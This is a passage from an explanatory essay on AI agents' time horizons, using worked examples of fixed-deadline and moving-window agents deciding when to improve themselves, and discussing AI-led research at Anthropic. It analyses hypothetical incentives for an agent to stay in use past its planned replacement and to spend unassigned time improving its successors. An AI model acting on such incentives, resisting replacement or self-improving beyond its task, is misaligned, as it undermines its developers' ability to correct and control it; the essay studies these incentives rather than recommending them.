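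This reasoning is less convincing for notes than for the button. An agent can usually check whether its predecessor left notes. If it did, the agent can use them without writing any of its own, because its choice cannot change what the predecessor did. A commenter on the post adds that standard reinforcement learning should teach reward-seeking agents to act selfishly in such situations, as long as training includes enough of them.

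Uncertainty about the date could have a similar effect. Suppose the button instead takes 10 points from every agent after the thousandth step. An agent that doesn't know which step it is on should not press it if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it has passed that point, because it could lose the points itself. By analogy, an agent that doesn't know how much time it has left should base its investments on the average gain over the horizons it considers possible. A system told that its task ends today may therefore still prepare for tomorrow if it doubts this.

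The post also warns that rewarding a model only for immediate results may not make it value only those results, and that even a model that does can behave badly if it values the wrong thing in the present.

### A deadline and a moving window

Two agents whose objectives both cover twelve hours can behave very differently. One might count only results before midnight, so its horizon shrinks as midnight approaches, like that of a worker with a fixed retirement date. The other might always count the next twelve hours, so its horizon stays the same length.

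Suppose each AI agent can raise its productivity by 10 per cent for every hour it spends improving itself, without limit. It should then improve itself whenever it has more than ten hours left.

| Time since the start | Agent with a fixed deadline | Agent with a moving window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 12 hours left, improves itself | 12 hours ahead, improves itself |
| 2 hours | 10 hours left, starts producing | 12 hours ahead, keeps improving |
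| 12 hours | Finished, with 12.2 hours' worth of output | 12 hours ahead, has produced nothing |

The agent with the moving window keeps improving itself, always planning to start work in two hours and never doing so. If the window is shorter than ten hours, the agent never improves itself, even if it runs for years. A short objective therefore limits self-improvement more reliably when the window is well below the break-even horizon than when it is slightly above it.

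Diminishing returns prevent the endless delay. If the growth rate starts at 10 per cent an hour and halves with every five hours spent on improvement, the agent with the twelve-hour window starts producing after about 80 minutes. However long it had been running, it would stop to improve itself again whenever it found a new improvement that would add more output within twelve hours than it lost by stopping. The agent with the deadline would become less willing to stop as midnight approached.

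Workers can lengthen their horizon by retiring later. An agent could similarly gain from staying in use longer, but only if its objective extends past the date when it would otherwise be replaced. For example, if its objective covers the next ten years but its developers plan to replace it in a month, staying in use gives it more time to benefit from what it learns. An agent whose objective ends at midnight gains nothing from staying in use until morning, because nothing that happens after midnight counts toward that objective.

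An agent that cares only about today's results would also gain nothing by rewriting its objective to include tomorrow's. It places no value on tomorrow's results now, and after the change it might save some of today's effort for them. A worker who delays retirement differs because she already cares about her life after 65.

The agent with the moving window has a reason to change its objective, but in the other direction. At the start, it wants to produce as much as possible in the next twelve hours, but it can foresee that it will keep putting off the work. If it could commit to a fixed deadline at midnight, it would produce 12.2 hours' worth of output instead of none.

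### AI systems that help to build AI

AI systems already do much of the work of developing their successors. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

This differs from the self-improvement that Omohundro predicted because the company decided to invest, and it can expect to earn money from better models for years. A copy of Claude that spends an afternoon fixing training code may have no objective beyond getting the code to work. An employee can likewise spend her last week before retirement writing a manual that the firm will use for ten years.

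Much of AI research can be divided into tasks that suit agents with short-term objectives. Carlsmith gives examples from safety research, such as finding bugs, running brief experiments and drafting papers for people to review. A developer can combine the results of thousands of such tasks into a far more capable model even if none of the agents values that outcome. A rising share of AI-led research is therefore evidence of the models' ability and the developer's plans, but little evidence of how far ahead the models' own objectives extend.

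Stronger evidence about a model's own horizon would come from work nobody assigned. If agents took time from their tasks to improve later versions of themselves, and did so more often when they expected those versions to be used longer, their developers' plans alone would not explain the pattern.
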